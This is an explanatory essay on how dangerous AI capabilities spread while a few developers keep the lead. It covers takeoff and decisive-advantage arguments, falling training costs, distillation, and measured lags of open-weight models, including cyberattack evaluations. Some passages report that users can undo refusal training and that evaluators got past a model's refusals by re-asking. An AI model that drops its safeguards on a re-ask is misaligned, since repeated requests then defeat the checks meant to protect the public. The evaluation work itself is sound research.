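# Strategy when dangerous AI capabilities spread but the lead stays with a few developers

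## What it means for capabilities to spread while the lead stays with a few

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and other groups should do about AI systems that could cause harm on a very large scale. The answer depends largely on how many groups have such systems. A government can talk to three companies that are able to build a model that finds and exploits flaws in a power grid's software, but talking will not be enough if three hundred groups can build one. Much early writing on the subject assumed roughly the first case. The situation in 2026 is a mixture of the two, because abilities that only the leading companies had a few months ago turn up in models that anyone can download, but by then the same companies have moved on to stronger ones.

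The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones that outsiders know about. Followers are developers who reach, after a delay, levels of capability the frontier reached earlier. Capability diffusion is the growth in the number of actors who can use a given AI capability.

### The few-projects picture

The few-projects picture is the assumption that only a handful of projects will hold the AI capabilities that decide how things turn out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future, and called the condition for this a decisive strategic advantage: a technological and general superiority large enough for complete world domination. A project in that position could go on to form a singleton, Bostrom's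 word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. (The agency could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.)

How far the leader pulls ahead depends on the speed of what Bostrom called "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond the combined abilities of humanity. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it side by side and none gets far ahead. Intermediate speeds are harder to judge. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leading project has a six-month head start, so that both projects are in takeoff at once. Suppose also that it takes the first nine months to build a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and that this system reaches superintelligence in the last three. The leader then finishes in month twelve, while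 the follower doesn't reach the self-improvement point until month fifteen, so a six-month head start has become an enormous lead in capability. A lead of six months is not unusual. In the Cold War technology races that Bostrom compared, the gap between first and second ranged from about one month to five years.

If a few developers keep the lead, strategy depends on reaching their projects. One can persuade the projects' leaders to be careful, give their engineers a method of alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers intend), or have governments regulate the projects or take them over. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a government could probably monitor very large projects fairly easily but might miss small projects that were secret from the start.

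Three years after the book, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* explained why having few developers helps with safety. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can only begin once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to do it, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead by stopping. If there are many rivals, at least one is probably willing to go ahead without safeguards, and it is also harder to bring them all into an agreement.

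In the same reading-group post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, pointing out that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. It also usually sells or leases what it has, because technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a strong argument against the idea that a small team could dominate the world, but it doesn't settle whether a few very large companies could stay some months ahead of everyone else for years.

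Later strategists continued to focus on the number of leading projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single Western effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) with several, and argues very tentatively against a single one because it would concentrate power.

### Two claims that can come apart

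The few-projects picture joins two claims:

- (a) Only a few actors can hold dangerous capabilities.
- (b) Only a few actors can lead.

Claim (a) is about how capable a model is in absolute terms, and claim (b) is about how it ranks against others. The difference hardly matters in a fast takeoff, because one project becomes both the leader and the only holder of the dangerous capability within the same few weeks. It matters a lot when progress is slower. A model that can break into a hospital's network threatens the hospital whether it is the best in the world or the twentieth best, at least until someone uses a better model to find and fix the network's flaws.

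An actor far behind the frontier might still be able to cause a catastrophe. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage tends to obscure this risk because it requires domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it. For example, an attack that wrecked civilization and the attacker along with it would be a catastrophe, but it would give nobody a decisive strategic advantage.

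Bostrom came close to drawing this distinction in the book's discussion of monitoring. A government may be able to keep track of the leading project by watching only the several best-resourced ones. To stop everyone from doing the work, it would have to watch far more widely, because small groups and individuals can also make some progress. The first task relies on (b), and the second is manageable only if something like (a) is true.

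Either claim can be true or false, which gives four combinations:

| | (b) true: a few developers lead | (b) false: nobody is clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **(a) true: few hold dangerous capabilities** | The few-projects picture. Persuade, align or regulate those projects. | Many developers are level, but doing harm takes something scarce besides AI. Guard the scarce thing. |
| **(a) false: many hold dangerous capabilities** | The split case. Oversee the leaders for what only they can do, and prepare society for what many can do. | An open field. Build defences everywhere, and look for rules that very many actors will accept. |

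Scarce physical inputs can make (a) true and (b) false. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe that nuclear nonproliferation (policy that limits who can obtain a capability) was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. An attack with a biological weapon also requires materials, specialized equipment and tacit knowledge, the skills people learn in a laboratory and rarely write down. A hundred equally good AI models would not by themselves enable a hundred groups to carry one out. Kapoor and Narayanan see no bottleneck comparable to uranium for AI models themselves, and they favor resilience, meaning policy that reduces the harm done by those who have already obtained a capability.

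People disagree about how bad it is for (a) to fail. In the openness paper, Bostrom worried that at some level of technology attack might become cheap while protection stayed prohibitively expensive. His example is an engineered microorganism. If many people hold it independently, somebody eventually releases it, perhaps by accident, for blackmail or in a war. Elon Musk, speaking as a founder of OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view in a passage Bostrom quotes. He argued that the best protection against misuse is for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small set of people has an overwhelming share of its power. The split case should worry both of them, because it combines a crowd that may include careless or malicious people with a small group on top.

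In the split case, many actors hold capabilities that are dangerous in absolute terms, while a few developers remain clearly ahead. It holds for some capabilities and not yet for others. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of a large developer that is first to reach a dangerous capability X. By the time a smaller company reaches X, the large developer has reached Y, which is even more dangerous. The assumption that only a few projects have a dangerous capability is then still accurate for Y but no longer for X.

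### Compute, weights and access

How X gets from one developer to the next depends on what an AI model physically is. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Software runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is one of the few things about a model that a regulator can quantify in advance, and some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

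Running the finished model also takes computation, known as inference compute. A single answer takes very little compared with training, but the total grows with use. Heim and Pilz note that a developer with a large budget can run more copies of a model, or run them faster, so two actors with the same weights can have quite different amounts of power.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. A developer that keeps its weights private sells hosted access, meaning that customers send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls. The developer can then watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), stresses that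 releasing the weights permanently gives up these controls. Copies circulate on private machines, and users can often undo the training that made a model refuse harmful requests.

Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can use and modify it but may be unable to rebuild it, let alone build its successor. This is one reason release can undermine (a) without undermining (b).

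Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights.

### How a capability reaches new actors

Capabilities spread through at least five channels, and they differ in what they pass on.

- Cheaper training. Chips and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. Other groups can then reproduce a capability even if its first developer shares nothing, though the same improvements also help that developer to move further ahead.
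- Released weights. A developer, often a follower, publishes a model that has reached the level in question, and everyone with suitable hardware has it at once. What the developer publishes is still a choice. In October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from a model before releasing the weights.
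- Distillation. Part of a strong model's ability passes to a weaker developer through ordinary questions and answers.
- Theft. An intruder or an insider copies the weights. The thief gets what an open release would have provided, and the public may not know that it has happened.
- Hosted access. Customers use the frontier model itself with no delay at all, but only within the developer's filters and for as long as the developer allows.

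Theft of the newest weights, or distillation from the newest model, can bring a follower closer to the front. A leader that published its best weights would also give away much of its lead. Releases by followers and cheaper training mostly spread capabilities that the leaders reached some time ago. Some capabilities may never have belonged to the leaders. Heim and Pilz mention specialized models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host. Such models could help in making a bioweapon and may need little training compute.

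In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that was one of the best at hacking at the time. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, followed in June. AISI gave both models the same 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, cryptography and related skills, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically trained beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level. On the tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

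On a longer test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the result does not show how much harm a criminal could do with the model against a well-protected target. Still, in June anyone could freely copy a model with a level of skill that customers in February could only rent from a few companies.

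The leading developers had also advanced in April, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that in a British and American evaluation in July, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The order is similar for general ability, but the gaps are smaller. On the index that Mozilla used, the four best models at the start of September were closed and the next four were open. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the newer Kimi had matched an American model's level within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

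While (a) and (b) both held, nobody drafting a policy had to say which one it needed. The distinction matters now that (a) can fail while (b) still holds. A pact among the leading companies to slow down is useful only if those companies are the leaders, which is (b). Asking the same companies to withhold a dangerous capability keeps it out of circulation only while nobody else has it, which is (a). A law that applies above a compute threshold may depend on both, if it assumes that the large training runs are also the dangerous ones and that only a few developers can afford them. So the question for each of the main policies is whether it relied on (a), (b) or both, and how much of it still works when only (a) fails.

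## Why cheaper training spreads capabilities without ending the lead

Claim (a), that only a few actors can hold dangerous capabilities, is hard to sustain when training gets cheaper every year. Claim (b), that only a few can lead, can still hold, even if a small company can soon train a model as good as today's best for a hundredth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that whatever makes training cheaper for small developers makes it cheaper for large ones too, and the large ones can use the savings to train something better.

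### One improvement, two effects

Their account, which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in 2025, starts with money. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how much performance those operations produce. Performance, *p*, means something directly measurable, such as a model's accuracy on a test. So:

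$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

*f_h* rises over time as chips improve, and *f_a* rises as training methods improve. Any given amount of spending therefore buys more performance next year than it does now. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect.

The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as training gets cheaper. Suppose reaching some level takes $10 million today. Next year the same sum will take a developer past that level. Because performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach the original level, and more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

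Pilz and colleagues describe how three kinds of actor reach "Capability X", which a model acquires once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to reach that level. As efficiency improves, a large investor can, then a secondary actor, such as a company that trains models for its own products without trying to advance the frontier, and eventually an individual or a university group. By then the same improvements have let the large investor, with its much bigger budget, reach a Capability Y that the others still lack. The argument applies whether X is useful or dangerous.

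### How fast the price falls

According to the paper, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the price performance of AI chips doubled about every 24 months between 2006 and 2021. Together, these rates halve the cost of training a model to a given performance about every 6.5 months (1/9 + 1/24 = 11/72 of a halving per month). At that pace, a training cost of $100 million falls to $1 million after 6.6 halvings, or about 43 months. By then, a developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

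The rate for algorithms comes from image recognition, and newer estimates for language models vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale and calculated how much training compute it took to reach a given level. Their central estimate is that this compute falls sixfold each year. The calculation depends on how much capability extra compute adds, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the estimated reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts the rate at about 3.5 times a year.

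Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models, measured how much efficiency fell each time, compared how different designs improve with scale, and extrapolated to large models. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and its author's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

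The table redoes the sum with each rate, on the assumption that chips still double in price performance every 24 months.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Months from $100 million to $10 million | Months from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1× | 25 | 51 |
| Pilz and colleagues (image recognition) | 2.5× | 22 | 43 |
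| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 17 | 35 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 13 | 26 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10 | 21 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 9 | 18 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 6 | 12 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how soon after someone reaches a capability someone else can reach it with less compute. Capability diffusion depends on this speed. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the capability is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs.

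MIRI takes the models that reached a given score with the least compute so far and draws a line through them over time. Some of these lines have only two or three points, and their slopes range from a 2-fold to a roughly 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. In the comments on the analysis on the LessWrong forum, one critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. The author reran the numbers without them and got 16 and 44 instead of 16 and 60, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but made a forecast for the following year that implied a 13-fold fall. The author's overall guess was 20-fold. For catch-up, a 10- to 20-fold fall per year seems a fair estimate, although the evidence is also consistent with 3-fold or 50-fold.

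Any of these rates can be turned into a lag. If the total cost of a capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a follower that can spend 1/*r* of what the leader spent arrives after

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI's best guess is that *g* is about 14, which puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's money about ten months behind. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of a leading closed model that was only four months old. Cheaper training alone would produce a four-month lag only if the follower spent about 40% as much as the leader. A well-funded company might manage that. A student couldn't, but could still get GLM-5.2 that June because its weights were open.

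Released weights explain the student. The lag for small actors is the lag of the quickest developer that publishes, whatever their own budgets are.

Distillation may partly explain how followers keep up. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. A thirtyfold saving equals about 16 months of ordinary progress at Epoch AI's rate, but BERT was tiny by current standards, so the saving may not carry over to today's models. Distillation also does little for the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from. In an essay on spending, Epoch AI says distillation mostly produces an access effect, which makes it a nearly pure case of (a) failing while (b) holds.

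Some fast following owes more to good engineering. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compare DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. They credit DeepSeek's algorithms but note that some people doubt the reported hours. Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation contributes overall. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and still found a sixfold yearly fall, but their study differs from MIRI's in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to show distillation's effect.

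### When the assumptions fail

The basic account assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves, which is clearly false given released weights and distillation. It also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements, that budgets stay constant and that performance has no ceiling.

Equal access to improvements was more realistic when companies published their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished advances to spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), secret and shared techniques contribute about equally to making smaller models efficient, while scale matters most at the frontier. If so, secrecy slows followers more than it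 helps leaders advance.

Even published advances may favour the large developers, because some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a made-up example of one that doubles efficiency in a run of 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by a thousand at 10^25. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a real example in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed about an eighth of the compute that the older LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. They estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for developers at the largest scales. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of that gain,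 measured on a logarithmic scale. For someone training very small models, the gain over the whole period was less than a hundredfold.

This result extrapolates a long way, from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 FLOP to training runs of 10^22 and more. But it agrees with Sanderson and colleagues, who combined three techniques that help at any scale and gained only a factor of 3.5. Josephson, a member of that team, adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that scale-dependent advances are also hard to discover without a lot of compute, because they can look useless or even harmful in a small test. Scale-dependence probably widens the gap between hobbyists and companies more than the gaps among companies, since a follower with a few hundred million dollars already works at a scale where the big gains appear.

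Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 comparison of old and new training recipes, attributes most of the improvement between 2019 and 2025 to better training text and comparatively little to better model designs. Some of the best text collections are public, so followers also get that part of the progress, but companies keep other data to themselves.

The assumption of constant budgets is false, and rising budgets help the leaders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a figure that includes much besides training.

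Efficiency may push budgets up, because a very large training run becomes a better investment when the same sum buys a better model. According to Epoch AI's essay on spending, compute budgets grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly getting cheaper to run. The essay also gives a precedent for the opposite, in which spending on computers in general rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share of the economy, perhaps because people had most of the computing they wanted.

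If followers catch up in AI, the leaders will have reached a ceiling on useful performance. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth almost nothing. The application can also set the ceiling. For example, a device that obeys a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing when its model learns rarer words. As leaders near a ceiling, they benefit less from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to help everyone else, so the followers close in.

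### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" language models, those with small, fixed budgets, will become nearly as good as the best.

The argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. Experiments show that loss falls with training compute *C* along a curve of this form:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

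*L₀* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper uses *A* = 1070, *α* = 0.155 and *L₀* = 1.7. Returns diminish steeply with an exponent this small, since ten times the compute removes only 30% of the removable loss.

Now take two developers who each start with a $1,000 training run and use the same kind of data. One of them never spends more than $1,000. The other multiplies its spending by *g_i* = 3.57 every year. Both get better chips (*g_h* = 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (*g_a* = 2.8 a year). If *C₀* is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap in loss after *t* years is

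$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too. It widens first, while the big spender pulls away, and it peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

With these values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the big spender's run then costs $336 million and the other developer's still costs $1,000. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years. Spending can't grow this fast for long, because by year twenty a single run would cost more than $100 trillion. The argument still holds, because slower growth in spending would only bring the two developers closer together.

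People who only want to run a model can catch up sooner. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the user can soon afford to run the best model, provided its developer sells access or publishes the weights.

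Their evidence from actual models is limited. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best models and those in a fixed, low price range has narrowed quickly. But when they compare models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looks constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

The same formulas also give the lag in time, which grows even while the gap in loss closes. The $1,000 developer reaches in year *t* the loss that the big spender reached in year *s* when (*g_a g_h*)^*t* equals (*g_a g_h g_i*)^*s*, so *t* is about 1.93 times *s*. The small developer gets the big spender's year-five model between years nine and ten, and the lag grows by almost a year every year. A follower whose budget grows as fast as the leader's stays a constant number of months behind. Whether the gap in loss or the lag in time matters more depends on what the last small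 reductions in loss allow a model to do.

### What a small gap is worth

Two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede that learning the rules of arithmetic hardly improves a model's average prediction, because arithmetic makes up only a small part of ordinary text. Pilz and colleagues expect usefulness to jump when performance passes certain thresholds. For example, a language model that can't quite write coherent sentences is useless as a chatbot, while a slightly better one can support a business. If the leader has passed such a threshold and the followers are just short of it, the leader has a temporary monopoly.

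But a threshold protects the leader only until the followers cross it. Once they do, most of the harm from some dangerous uses becomes possible, such as running a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

The same MIT group narrowed its claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that convergence depends on what one measures. Any score with a maximum converges, because both developers approach the same limit. For a score without a maximum, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few things anyone cares about grow that slowly. The group proves this condition for curves that behave regularly.

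A measure of one kind can often be restated as a measure of the other kind. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and a model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point and is converging, but the second model can handle tasks ten times as long. The cheap model will soon be good enough for an engineer who checks the work every few hours, while an engineer who wants to hand over a month-long project will keep paying for the best one.

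Zero-sum competition is a harder case for the convergence argument, because only the ranking counts. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can take all the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to beat the other's argument. Fogelson and colleagues accept that such rewards can always go to the frontier model, however small its margin. A contest between an attacker and an active defender is partly like this. But a competition can also become less important. Chess programs still improve with more compute, yet any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, which is as much as most people would want from a chess program.

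Leaders also have more inference compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson reply that inference compute substitutes for training compute, so it should have the same diminishing returns. That is plausible for a single question, since more attempts can't raise the success rate above 100%. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer that runs more copies of a model to do more tasks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could keep an advantage this way even at a performance ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much such an advantage is worth economically.

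The most serious objection to the convergence argument may be that AI could speed up AI research. Pilz and colleagues note in a footnote that a leader might use its models to develop better algorithms and chips, and keep the results to itself. The formula for Δ*L* uses the same *g_a* for both developers. If the leader's private rate is higher, the gap grows, and if less progress reaches the public, the gap also lasts longer. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence still happens in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That is true of scores with a maximum, but convergence could take a very long time.

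How large this effect could get depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster. Epoch AI's review expresses this condition as a single number, the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, producing an "intelligence explosion" in software, and if it is below 1, the process dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. A shortage of training data would slow such an explosion without preventing it, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Compute may be a tighter limit, if Josephson is right that the value of the biggest algorithmic advances appears only in large experiments. In that case AI-driven research would speed up less than its enthusiasts expect, but most of the gains would go to the few developers that can afford the experiments.

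## How far behind the followers are, and by which measure

If the split case holds, open-weight models should keep reaching levels that only frontier models had recently reached, and the leading developers should have something better by then. Test results from 2025 and 2026 bear out both predictions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Published estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind, and much of that range comes from differences in what the estimates measure.

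### Computing a lag

The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first follower or open-weight model to reach it. If $T_c(s)$ is the date when a closed model first achieved a score $s$, and $T_o(s)$ is the date when an open-weight model first did, then

$$\text{lag}(s) = T_o(s) - T_c(s)$$

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many tests. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5, so the lag is about five months. That estimate depends on the scores, and Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the model to compare would be GPT-5 from August 2025, and the lag would be more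 than eight months.

The formula can include only gaps that have closed. Until an open-weight model matches the newest closed one, nobody knows how long that gap will last, so analysts measure backward from the follower's release date. A large jump by a leader therefore doesn't affect the result until a follower matches it.

Between releases, the followers' measured lag grows by one day each day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), gives both the lag at release and the later figure. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that had been on sale for 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag, still counted from the day Fable 5.1 went on sale, had grown to 93 days. EconoTimes reported this later figure, although catching up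 took 64 days.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months and 7 ECI points behind the best models overall. Its May 2026 update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), put the gap at four months and 8 points for the period since January. The one-month increase is small, and the estimate is noisy. The point gaps aren't comparable because the ECI scale changed between the two measurements. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October scores and less than 3 below it in the May scores.

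Raschka uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and looks at individual releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. So the best American and Chinese open-weight models were about three months apart.

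The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI assumes that each model *i* has a capability *θ* and each test question *j* a difficulty *δ*, and that the model answers correctly with probability

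$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

It then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. This is better than averaging raw scores, because questions that nearly every recent model gets right do little to help identify the best one. On three of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 and the top American models all scored 95% or more.

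A comparison of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026 measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using combined scores. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model crossing the same threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 130 days later. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag is four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private ones.

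All of these estimates concern open-weight models, and followers who keep their weights private can be closer to the leaders. Meta's closed model Muse Spark came out in April 2026, about two months after the first models to reach its score on Epoch AI's list. It scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later.

### Hacking

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking separately. In AISI's July 2026 study, GLM-5.2 equalled the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The study used 70 short tasks: 18 suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners and 8 to experts. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) per attempt. The open-weight models still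 matched the same closed ones when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each.

AISI's longer test, the 32-step attack on a simulated network, measures whether a model can sustain an attack by itself. The network has about 20 computers on four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the level of Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

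AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, based on the short tasks and the networks together. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models also cost less to run. A full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but this helps only if V4-Pro can sometimes succeed. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. Safeguards hardly interfered, as V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

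AISI's study probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. AISI used only a few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The closed models that open-weight models matched came out before the April jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether followers will repeat those jumps.

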